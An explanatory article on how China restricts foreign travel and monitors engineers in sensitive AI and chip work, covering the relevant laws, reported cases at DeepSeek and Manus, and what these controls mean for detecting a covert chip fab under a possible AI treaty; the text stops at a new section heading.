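# Travel restrictions and surveillance of engineers in sensitive Chinese technology programs

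## What are these controls, and why do they matter for finding a secret chip factory?

China restricts foreign travel for some of the people who work on its most sensitive technologies, and in 2026 it extended the practice to private AI companies. Engineers at the AI developer DeepSeek or the internet group Alibaba may now need official consent to go abroad, even on holiday, if officials consider their work strategically important. Bloomberg reported the rule in May 2026, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The story relied on anonymous sources and named no engineer subject to the rule.

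Such controls predate the AI boom. Beijing has for years limited travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, according to the same story. These limits raise questions about careers and civil liberties, and also about arms control. If governments one day agree to limit the chips that AI runs on, one of them might build a chip factory in secret, and the people who work there could reveal it. Rules that keep engineers in the country might help hide the factory, or might make little difference.

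What the controls are depends partly on which rule is meant, and news coverage often blurs this. When new border rules took effect in September 2026, the news agency AFP described them as "sweeping travel restrictions" on Chinese citizens, in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the rules more narrowly in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. The order widens the grounds on which the state can stop particular people at the border, but they point out that it creates no completely new system of exit approval. Stopping particular people at the border is different from requiring engineers to get permission before they book a flight.

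### Four measures, from mildest to harshest

*Travel reporting* is a duty to tell an employer or an authority about a trip, without needing its consent. Some AI engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans to the authorities before the approval rule arrived, according to The Straits Times. The engineer must know about the duty because she has to make the report. Failing to report does not by itself stop her at the airport, so any penalty comes later, from the employer or the authority. Reporting gives the authorities a record of who went where and, if they hear early enough, a chance to talk someone out of going.

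*Travel approval* adds a veto, because the engineer must get permission from an employer or an authority before each trip abroad. The employer commonly handles this in state bodies, but Bloomberg reports that in the private AI firms, government agencies impose the requirement and tell the people concerned. An engineer at one of these firms therefore knows she is on a list but may not know why, because officials choose people by their own assessment of each person's importance to the country, not by rank or employer alone.

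Enforcement is less clear. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, say that failing to get approval is generally an internal administrative matter, and that border officers don't enforce the requirement unless a competent authority has also issued a formal order. If so, an official who flies without permission may well get out, but would then have to answer to their employer. It is unclear whether the same holds for an engineer at a private firm, and Bloomberg's sources did not say what happens to someone who ignores the rule.

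Under *passport custody*, the employer or agency keeps the passport and releases it only for approved trips. China's state-owned enterprises do this with their senior executives and Communist Party officials. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, a Fortune newsletter, writes that Chinese institutions have also held the passports of academics and other public-sector employees for years. Without her passport, an engineer cannot get as far as border control for an ordinary international flight, so border police do not need to know anything about her. She knows about the restriction because she has handed the passport over. Custody feels much closer to a ban than approval does, but Song and Guan put both in the same legal category, as procedures internal to an organisation.

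An *exit ban* is a state authority's order that a named person may not leave the country, and immigration officers enforce it at the border. Two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, reportedly came under such a ban while officials investigated its sale to the American firm Meta. Someone who has an employer's permission to travel can still be banned from leaving, because a different authority decides on exit bans.

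The exit ban is also the only one of the four measures that can apply to a person without her knowledge. Normally the authority must tell her in writing the facts, the reasons and how to appeal. Article 6 of the September rules, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows it to skip this notice where giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer who wasn't notified might find out about the ban at passport control.

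This order of severity ranks the measures by how hard they make it to leave against the authorities' wishes. It is a poor guide to their practical effect, because an agency that refuses every travel request keeps an engineer in the country as surely as a ban does.

Engineers under travel controls may also be monitored at work. Their employer or a security agency watches which files they open, what they copy and whom they talk to. Unlike travel controls, which limit where engineers can go, monitoring limits what they can take out of the building or send from it. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even conversation could carry controlled technology across the border. An engineer could use any of these without leaving her home city, even if her passport were locked away.

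### Three aims that reports run together

*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), Bloomberg's follow-up story in The Business Times, reports that officials fear an "outflow of key technology and talent." Technology and talent can leave separately, and a government hiding a program also has to worry about the program being exposed, which the phrase doesn't mention.

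One aim of the controls is to keep people from being hired away. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* presents the 2026 rule as a policy to secure top-tier talent. The policy fails only if someone moves abroad and stays there, which takes a job offer, a visa and usually a household willing to come along. Travel controls are well suited to preventing such moves. The state also doesn't need to stop every departure, because a laboratory can keep working after losing three engineers out of a hundred.

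A different aim is to stop know-how from reaching competitors, whoever employs the engineer. An engineer can leak a good deal at a conference without leaving her job. Bloomberg's sources call guarding against technology leaks a key policy goal, and Asia Times (2026) describes the September border rules as a way to stop experienced engineers in export-controlled industries from passing on what they know. Travel controls only partly serve this aim, because they can block a trip to a conference but not a video call. The state can again tolerate some leaks, because a rival who learns one technique still has to work out the rest.

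The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also lists the fear that foreign governments could detain travelling executives for diplomatic leverage. A state could worry about this even if no secrets were at stake.

The controls can also serve to hide that a program exists. Neither of Bloomberg's two stories mentions this aim, and it would make no sense for DeepSeek, which sells its services openly. It applies to secret weapons programs and, for now hypothetically, to secret chip plants. Far less information has to leak for concealment to fail, only that a plant exists and roughly where it is.

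A state can keep an engineer at a hidden chip plant from joining a foreign chipmaker by holding her passport, but this doesn't stop her from revealing where the plant is. Suppose she tells a cousin at a New Year dinner that she has moved to a new chip plant outside a certain inland city and is not supposed to talk about it. The cousin repeats this on a business trip abroad, and a foreign analyst now knows where to point a satellite, even though the engineer gave away no technical secrets.

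One remark of that kind is not proof. People exaggerate, and the government can deny everything, so the analyst would still need imagery, purchase records or a second witness. But such a remark does mean that a good record at retaining engineers is weak evidence of an ability to keep a plant secret, since a program could retain every engineer and still be discovered.

### What a covert fab is, and who could reveal one

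A *fab* is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. Its machines use light to print circuit patterns in layers on thin silicon discs. Between printings, other machines etch, coat and clean the discs in rooms with almost no dust. The finest patterns require *EUV lithography*, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells commercially. A fab can make fairly advanced chips on older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects. A state that wanted EUV without ASML would have to develop the machine itself, in a second program with its own staff and secrets.

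A *covert fab* is one that a state hides from other states, for example to evade an agreement limiting AI chips. States have signed no such agreement, and neither Bloomberg story alleges that China is hiding a fab. The idea comes from researchers trying to work out in advance how one government could check another's promises. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes three ways to cheat on chip production. A state could under-report what its declared machines make, put undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a fab it never declares. Inspectors with access to a declared fab might catch the first two by metering the machines or checking the building against its plans. An undeclared fab gives them no known site to inspect, so the paper suggests that states use their own surveillance technology, such as satellites, to look for signs of construction,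 and track sales by suppliers of fab equipment and materials.

An undeclared fab would be especially damaging because so many other checks start from a count of the chips produced. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, tries to estimate the maximum size of a hidden AI data center. Of 20.2 million chips produced, it can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that. But the 20.2 million would not include chips from a covert fab, so the limit would no longer hold, and the analysts could not tell this from their own figures.

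A fab needs people with rare skills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts worldwide could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. It argues that without them, a country would find it very difficult to build its own state-of-the-art chip production. The estimate is wide and covers three professions, so it doesn't show how many people a single fab would employ. But it does suggest a group small enough that a determined foreign intelligence service could keep a list of names and notice when several of them disappear from public view.

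The specialists work alongside many more people in ordinary trades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that researchers, operators, ventilation technicians and hardware vendors all know something about a data center, and that interviews with them can reveal a site its government never declared. Applying this to fabs is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a fab also needs builders, ventilation crews and suppliers, and its equipment is more specialised than a data center's.

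The usual defence is *compartmentation*, which means telling each worker only what the job requires. For example, the technician who services the vacuum pumps need not learn what the chips are for or who ordered them. This protects know-how fairly well but does less to hide the plant's existence, because workers can generally tell that they are in a chip factory.

So a government that suspects its treaty partner has good reason to look for people who will talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblowing and national intelligence work among the ways to check compliance through personnel. Both may succeed without the suspected state's cooperation, but the paper notes that regular in-person contact, which helps whistleblowers come forward, is then harder to arrange.

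Travel controls affect that contact. The routes by which an insider's knowledge reaches outsiders, called *leak channels*, include emigration, trips abroad and contact at home. An engineer on holiday in Bangkok can meet a foreign official with little risk that her own security service is watching, while the same meeting at home could put her in prison. Whatever the government's motive, approval rules, passport custody and exit bans therefore narrow the channels that are safest for the insider and leave open the riskiest one, contact at home.

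*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that agencies looking for secret AI projects interview researchers "and those close to them", along with intercepting communications and other methods that governments once used to find covert weapons programs. In September 2026, according to The Business Times, Chinese agencies began to require approval for foreign trips by the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. Bloomberg's sources said this was to prevent the loss of know-how, and their account doesn't suggest that the agencies were hiding a plant. Even so, the requirement would make it harder for foreign agencies to interview those families. An executive's old classmate or a supplier's technician could still travel abroad.

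## Which Chinese rules allow an engineer to be kept in the country?

Officials can use either secrecy law or exit law to keep an engineer in China, which has no single law on engineers' travel. Secrecy law applies to people because of the posts they hold and requires them to ask permission before each trip. Exit law allows an authority to stop a named person at the border, whatever their job. Many public employers also have their own rules about passports.

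Lin, a hypothetical engineer, does her doctorate on a defence research project, designs chips at a state laboratory for six years and then joins a private AI firm. The rules that apply to her change with each move, and after the last one it is hard to say which rule, if any, requires her to ask permission before a holiday abroad.

### The student and the secret post

Lin has to give up her passport while she is still a postgraduate. The State Council Academic Degrees Committee's *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法* (2016), which sets national rules for postgraduates who handle state secrets, requires universities to keep these students' travel documents. Lin must apply to be classified as one of these students, with her supervisor's backing, before she starts the secret part of her research. If the university approves a trip abroad, she signs a secrecy pledge before leaving. Within a week of returning, she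 hands back her passport with a written account of how she followed the secrecy rules abroad. She also needs her supervisor's consent to attend a conference in China if foreign organisations or people take part.

The laboratory then hires her into a post that handles state secrets, which legally makes her one of the *secret-related personnel* (涉密人员). The controls on them come from the National People's Congress' State Secrets Law, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), whose revised text took effect in May 2024. Article 43 grades them as core, important or general, depending on how far their work involves secrets.

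The 2018 *涉密人员保密管理规定* of Nanchang Hangkong University, which does weapons research, illustrates how people are graded. The chief designer of a top-secret weapon is "core", and the head of a project one level of secrecy down is "important". People working on projects at the lowest level of secrecy and staff who look after secret files are "general". The rulebook predates the 2024 revision but uses the same three grades.

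Before Lin starts, the laboratory has to vet her. Article 50 of the law's implementing regulations, the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), requires her to answer truthfully and her former university to cooperate. The police and state security can help if the laboratory asks. The laboratory must also repeat the vetting periodically. Under the Nanchang rulebook, it does so every year for core staff, every three years for important staff and every five years for general staff.

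When vetting candidates, the university also rejects anyone whose spouse has settled abroad, and anyone who has no spouse and whose children have all settled abroad. Part of the control therefore happens before anyone asks to travel, because the people with the most obvious reason to leave never get the post.

The same body of law also provides for surveillance at work. Employers must regularly check how their secret-related personnel carry out their duties and audit the security of their information systems. Article 21 of the law requires them to limit each secret to as few people as possible, and to named individuals where possible. For secrets above the lowest level, the regulations also require a record of everyone who knows them, which gives investigators a list of suspects if a secret leaks.

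Article 29 forbids people to mention state secrets in private contact or correspondence. An engineer who told her cousin about a hidden plant would break this rule if the plant's existence were a state secret.

In return, Article 43 and Article 55 of the regulations both provide for "corresponding treatment or compensation" for people whose lawful rights suffer because of secrecy. Neither sets an amount. The Nanchang rulebook sets a monthly secrecy allowance of 300 yuan for core staff, 200 for important staff and 100 for general staff. The top rate is only about 40 US dollars, although other employers may well pay more.

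### Asking for a trip

Lin's first request to go abroad falls under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, which requires secret-related personnel to get approval before leaving the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The law covers all three grades and makes no exception for holidays.

Under Article 52 of the regulations, the laboratory's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinion, and then whoever has authority over the employee's personnel and foreign-affairs matters decides. Lin must take secrecy training before she leaves and promptly report relevant events while she is away. She is therefore subject to both travel approval and travel reporting. The two articles set no deadline for an answer and provide no way to appeal a refusal.

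At Nanchang Hangkong University, a general-grade employee can take a work trip with the approval of the head of their college. An important-grade employee also needs the consent of a university leader, and a core-grade employee needs the consent of an authority above the university. The rulebook bars private trips in principle and allows them only in special circumstances, with the same approvals. National law has no such presumption against private trips, so an employer's rules can be much stricter than the law they are based on.

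When staff come back, they fill in a form by hand, stating whether they contacted foreign organisations or people without approval, whether any foreign agency investigated them, whether they lost any materials and whether they changed their route. They return the form and their travel documents within seven working days. If they return the documents late, the university suspends approval of further trips, private or official.

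A form of this kind relies on honesty, and an engineer who met a foreign official in Bangkok would be unlikely to declare it. But the form makes hiding the meeting riskier, because she has to lie in writing to an employer that may hear of it some other way.

### Leaving the laboratory

When Lin resigns after six years, Article 46 of the law requires her employer to place her under a *post-employment secrecy period* (脱密期), during which she may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the rules. She must still keep the secrets after the period ends.

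Under Article 53 of the regulations, Lin attends a reminder talk and signs a leaving pledge in her last weeks at the laboratory. The laboratory collects her secret documents and equipment, cancels her access to its systems and decides how long her secrecy period will last. Neither the law nor the regulations set a length for any grade. Nanchang's rulebook doesn't either, and refers instead to how much the person knew and to other state rules. So Lin may already be leaving when she finds out how long she will have to wait.

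At Nanchang, people in their secrecy period remain under most of the controls for their old grade, but their allowance stops the month after they sign the agreement that starts the period. They might still be able to claim compensation under Article 43, but the rulebook doesn't include a procedure for doing so.

If an engineer leaves without permission, or seriously breaks the rules during the secrecy period, Article 54 of the regulations requires her employer to report her to the local secrecy authority. The authority can then take "measures" together with other departments, but the regulations don't define these. An employer that doesn't want to lose a good engineer could use the leaving procedure against her. A dispute over a rocket engineer who quit in 2018 drew public attention to such departures.

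The system is also harder to administer after Lin leaves the laboratory. The laboratory must still manage her secrecy period, but it no longer sees her every day, and her new firm may have no secrecy office. If she applies for a new passport and books a flight, the laboratory may hear about it only afterwards, unless an authority has already asked the border police to stop her.

### Passport custody of public employees

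The State Secrets Law and its implementing regulations require approval for each trip but do not mention passports, leaving the handling of documents to other rules. The 2016 measures explicitly cover document handling for secret-related students. Staff like those at Nanchang must hand in their documents under their employer's rules.

Passport custody also covers many people who know no state secrets, because public bodies use it to supervise officials. Song and Guan define a public official by the work a person does. The definition includes civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises, and people who perform public duties in institutions such as universities. On this reading, a university's vice-president is a public official, but a lecturer who only teaches and does research may not be.

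Institutions have a less clear legal basis for holding the passports of ordinary academics than for holding those of officials or secret-related personnel. An employer can still make handing over the passport a condition of the job, and a lecturer who wants to be promoted will probably comply without asking which legal provision allows it.

The text of the September 2026 border rules fits Song and Guan's narrower reading better than it fits the news coverage, which has treated the rules as the legal basis for these practices. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*, the rules formalise restrictions on civil servants, party cadres and employees of state firms. But Article 10, the provision on officials, applies to agencies that help people emigrate. It bars them from unlawfully helping officials or soldiers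 obtain foreign nationality or residence, and requires them to report such requests. That makes it harder for an official to prepare a life abroad in secret, but it does not affect approved trips such as a week in Thailand.

The new rules could still affect passport custody in practice. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the Financial Times that managers may become more reluctant to release passports or approve trips. A manager might lose his job if someone defects on a trip he approved, but he loses nothing by refusing a harmless one.

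### Exit bans that need no offence

The general power to impose an exit ban comes from the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), also translated as the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which took effect in July 2013. Article 12 lists who may not leave the country. Most of the categories involve ordinary legal trouble, such as a criminal charge, an unfinished sentence or a civil case in which a court has ordered the person to stay.

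Article 12(5) lets a competent department of the State Council, China's cabinet, bar people from leaving without a court case if they may endanger national security and interests. Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, similarly lets the State Council's national security department bar a citizen from leaving for a certain period if their departure might endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. State security organs at provincial level or above can also bar suspected spies from leaving.

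The Article 33 test closely resembles the State Secrets Law's test for refusing a trip, but it applies to every citizen, including people who have never held a secret post. It does not require an offence, only that officials conclude that harm might follow if the person left. In principle, it could cover an AI engineer with a clean record and a job offer in California if a security official considered her knowledge important enough.

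Officials could already impose exit bans before the 2026 rules. Media reported one on the chief executive of Manus as early as March 2026, according to the Japanese export-control body CISTEC in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). The new rules took effect six months later, so officials must have relied on an older power.

### What Order No. 841 added

State Council Order No. 841 took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry or another competent department of the State Council to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate export-control, technology-trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

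The clause requires a violation, so Song and Guan conclude that nobody may be kept in the country solely because of her occupation or employer. But it doesn't require a court or agency to have punished the violation first. By contrast, the same article's provision on passport fraud and illegal border crossing applies only to people who have already served administrative detention.

Possible harm is also enough to justify a ban. Dai Menghao, a trade lawyer at King & Wood, told the Financial Times that the phrase "may endanger" gives the authorities considerable discretion and a clearer way to ban employees of private companies from leaving the country.

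The clause also sets no time limit on bans in technology cases, as Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, and other commercial lawyers have noted. Bans for passport fraud, or for unlawful acts abroad that harm national security, last between six months and three years. Because techniques in AI and chip design age quickly, a technology ban could outlast the value of what the engineer knows.

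CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly than Song and Guan do, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific law such as the export-control rules. Song and Guan's reading is better, because the technology clause requires a violation and the clause on conduct abroad requires unlawful acts. In practice, though, CISTEC's conclusion is nearly right for engineers, since Article 12(5) and the Counter-Espionage Law already allow exit bans without a violation.

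Article 3 of Order No. 841 also requires people applying to leave to give true and lawful reasons. Immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons, and can refuse exit to anyone who lies. If Lin said she was going on holiday and an officer found details of a job interview in Singapore on her phone, the officer could refuse her exit without using Article 4 or needing a decision by the commerce ministry.

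Article 6 entitles people under an exit ban to a written explanation, subject to the exception already described for national security and criminal cases. It also allows border officers to tell a traveller only what the deciding authority put in its notice to the officers. An engineer who learns of her ban at passport control may therefore not hear the reason, which makes the ban hard to contest. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, says in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that because officials define national security so broadly, people could easily face bans without even these basic protections.

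The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, tried to calm worries about the measures by saying they were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not at ordinary travellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). This is probably true for most travellers, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who isn't sure whether something she told a foreign colleague was legal.

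### What counts as a violation

Whether an engineer can be kept in the country depends on export law. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' Export Control Law (*中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) applies when anyone moves a listed item out of China, and also when a Chinese citizen supplies one to a foreign organisation or person. Listed items include the related technical data. A Chinese engineer could therefore break this law in a Shanghai meeting room by handing a controlled design file to a visiting foreign engineer.

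The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2020) separately covers technology transferred abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including patent licences, trade secrets and technical services. It does not list taking a job with a foreign company. However, a new employer usually wants what the engineer knows, and it is unclear when using that knowledge becomes an unlicensed transfer. Song and Guan recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor, which suggests they see a risk in the move even though it is not itself an offence.

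On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the draft comes close to everyday work at a leading AI company. The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities. It would also restrict some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors. It would exempt AI technology that is already public through open-source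 release or academic papers.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that registration is a filing and does not require official consent. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control along with the technology. The ministry can add other cases by notice, but it has not so far listed conference trips or job changes.

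The draft could still bring more engineers under Order No. 841. If model weights become a restricted technology, an engineer who sends them to a colleague abroad without a licence commits the kind of violation needed to apply the technology clause. This is an inference from reading the two texts together, as the announcement does not mention exit bans.

How officials will use the clause is still unclear. Greenberg Traurig's *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans*, an alert for multinational companies, noted that no implementing rules or guidance had appeared when it was written. No ban under the technology clause has become public since then, but this is only weak evidence that none has been imposed, because Article 6 lets the authorities keep a ban secret even from the person banned.

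### Lin at the private firm

When Lin starts at the AI firm, her secrecy period from the laboratory is still running, so the State Secrets Law still restricts her travel. If that period ends two years later, she must still keep the laboratory's secrets, but she no longer holds a secret post and is not a public official. If her new work involves no state secrets, the approval duty in Article 45 doesn't apply to her.

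Lin could come back under the State Secrets Law without changing jobs, because it applies to secret work whoever owns the company. Under Articles 41 and 42, private firms may take on such work if they meet the secrecy requirements, and some kinds, including weapons research, need a special licence. The regulations also require the firm to be at least a year old and the staff on the secret work to be, normally, Chinese nationals. If Lin's firm won a contract to build a model for the military and put her on it, she would need approval for her next holiday abroad.

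Most of her colleagues would not need this approval, yet Bloomberg's sources say that agencies require some AI staff at private firms to get it. No published rule found so far clearly requires it of private employees who hold no secret post. Order No. 841 does not, and on Song and Guan's reading, working for DeepSeek or Alibaba would not be enough for a ban under it. The rule reported for spouses and children has even less legal support, because the State Secrets Law requires approval only for the secret-related personnel themselves.

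One possible explanation is that officials have quietly classified some of the work at these firms. Outsiders could not easily tell, because under Article 15 of the State Secrets Law, the lists of what counts as secret in each field need only be published "within the relevant scope", which can mean to the people who have to apply them. But the reports don't fit this explanation very well, because officials are said to choose people for their importance to the country, whereas the law grades them by the secrets their posts involve.

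It seems more likely that the agencies rely on an unpublished instruction, or on informal pressure from officials who could impose a ban if someone refused. Officials can apply such pressure without a new rule. A university lecturer in Guangzhou told the Financial Times that he had cancelled a trip to the United States, at a cost of about $2,000, after a phone call from someone claiming to represent the immigration authorities. The call came before Order No. 841 took effect, and he may never have been under any ban. An engineer at an AI firm who got a similar call would have little reason to test whether the caller had legal authority.

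If the Chinese state were building a covert fab, it could use existing laws to classify the project, grade its posts by secrecy level and require approval for every trip. Article 30 of the regulations also requires work on top-secret products to take place at closed sites.

The controls would probably be looser for people on the edges of the project. The Nanchang rulebook requires cleaners, guards and similar staff who might come across secrets to be trained, sign a pledge and never enter secret areas alone, but it doesn't require them to get travel approval. Contractors' employees sign pledges and work in restricted areas. A fab's managers could write stricter rules, but each group they added would mean more people to vet, more passports to store and more former workers to track.

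## What has been reported at Chinese AI companies since 2025?

No published law clearly requires engineers at private AI firms to get permission to travel, so the evidence that some need it comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg did most of the original reporting, and all four relied on anonymous sources. The controls they describe grew stricter, from advice about trips to the United States in February 2025 to a requirement in September 2026 that holidays by executives' children be approved.

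### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. According to a summary in Taipei Times (2025), officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress and that a foreign government might detain an executive. The Journal compared the second risk to the case of Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States.

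GigaLaw's *Chinese Authorities Tell AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting U.S.* reproduces the Journal's opening sentence, in which the authorities are "instructing" people to avoid the U.S. That word makes the measure sound firmer than it was, since GZERO Media (2025) describes warnings from officials in the technology hubs and no official ban.

*Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, a fuller summary in The Asia Business Daily, reports that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, advised executives in AI, robotics and similar industries to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who still went did not need approval, but they had to report their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met.

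Advice from an official can still have the same effect as a refusal. According to the same summary, the founder of a large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on the authorities' instructions, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The cancelled trip is better evidence because the Journal's sources attributed it to an instruction. Liang's company had become world famous only weeks before the summit, and he may have had other reasons to stay at home.

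Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered requests for comment. Officials in three places gave the same advice, which suggests an instruction from the central government, but no such instruction appears in the summaries.

### DeepSeek's passports

Two weeks later, in mid-March, The Information published Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention for the strong results and low cost of its R1 model, released in January 2025. Three people familiar with the company said that its executives had forbidden some of the staff who develop its models to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

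In the original report, DeepSeek limited travel and the provincial government screened investors. Reports about passports also describe travel restrictions imposed by the company. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) quotes The Information as reporting that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees, and adds that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, was keeping them. Kylie Robison of The Verge described the purpose as protecting "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets." According to NDTV, High-Flyer held the passports so that these employees could not leave China without approval. By that account, travel was restricted but not completely banned.

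DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, and the travel restrictions covered only some of them. Neither The Decoder nor Firstpost reports a response from DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

Noqta (2026), a technology site, writes that Zhejiang's authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. The claim appears in its summary of Bloomberg's later story on travel approval, but that story doesn't mention headhunters, and Noqta introduces the claim only with "are said to." The claim is plausible, since a province that screens a company's investors might also warn headhunters away from its staff, but it needs a better source.

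It is still unknown who ordered the passports to be held. The Decoder says it could have been the company or the authorities. Several things point to the state. Officials in the same province were already discouraging travel and screening DeepSeek's investors, and protecting state secrets is normally a government's concern.

But DeepSeek also had its own reasons to keep its engineers. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) relays a Chinese fundraising site's report that Liang met potential investors in May 2026 and made them promise not to hire DeepSeek's staff or encourage staff to start competing ventures. That was more than a year after the passport story, so it shows only that the company had a motive. Executives most likely collected the passports because they knew what officials wanted, with or without an order, but this is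 a guess.

### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It launched its product in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and team from China to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry into whether the sale had complied with rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

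In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing: Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist. Three people told the Financial Times that officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Neither founder had been charged with anything.

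Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* adds that the co-founders could still travel within China. Reuters, whose report Mint carried, could not immediately verify the story, and the police ministry did not immediately respond. A Meta spokesperson said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" but did not address the ban.

On 27 April the planning agency announced that the authorities had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August, Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed a new Financial Times report that China planned to lift the travel ban. Xiao had told his staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon.

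According to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, published on 8 October 2026, the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both men, and Xiao was back in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus launched its new version there. His exit ban therefore lasted about six months at most.

This is the best-supported case, because it involves two named people and two newspapers had their own sources. The reports are also consistent with Xiao being back in Singapore after the company separated from Meta. But the government has confirmed less than the press reported. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce and foreign ministries on the takeover but doesn't mention any exit ban.

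The Manus case is a poor guide to how ordinary engineers are treated. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing objected to Meta as a buyer, not to Manus's business. The founders' travel ban ended after the deal did, which fits her reading. Officials seem to have used the ban to keep the two founders within reach during a dispute, whereas a rule requiring approval for travel applies even to people who aren't in a dispute.

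A person close to the deal told the newspaper that officials' handling of Manus could guide how China regulates other multinational companies, especially in AI. If so, founders who sell their companies to foreign buyers have more reason to expect an exit ban than engineers taking holidays abroad.

### Approval before trips abroad

Bloomberg reported on travel approval at private AI firms on 26 May 2026. The Straits Times version lists startup founders, researchers and executives among those government agencies had informed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to requests for comment.

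The agencies choose people by their importance to the country, so rank and employer alone don't determine who is on the list. For example, Alibaba might employ two engineers of the same rank, one training its most capable model and the other improving product recommendations on its shopping site. The agencies could list only the first.

An engineer could make a reasonable guess from her job about whether the earlier controls applied to her. The 2025 advice went mainly to founders, executives and leading researchers, and DeepSeek's restrictions covered people who worked on its models. Under the 2026 rule, she has to guess what an official thinks of her, and the reports don't describe any published test or score.

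Selecting individuals should also make it harder to escape the rule by changing jobs, because an agency that lists someone for her skills might keep her on the list after she moves to a small start-up. Bloomberg's sources didn't say whether this happens, or whether anyone has ever come off the list.

Bloomberg acknowledged that its sources did not know how broadly the curbs would apply, which levels of seniority they would cover or which roles the agencies might add. Disclosing these gaps makes the story more credible, but the gaps also mean it cannot support claims about "China's AI engineers" as a group.

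### Spouses and children

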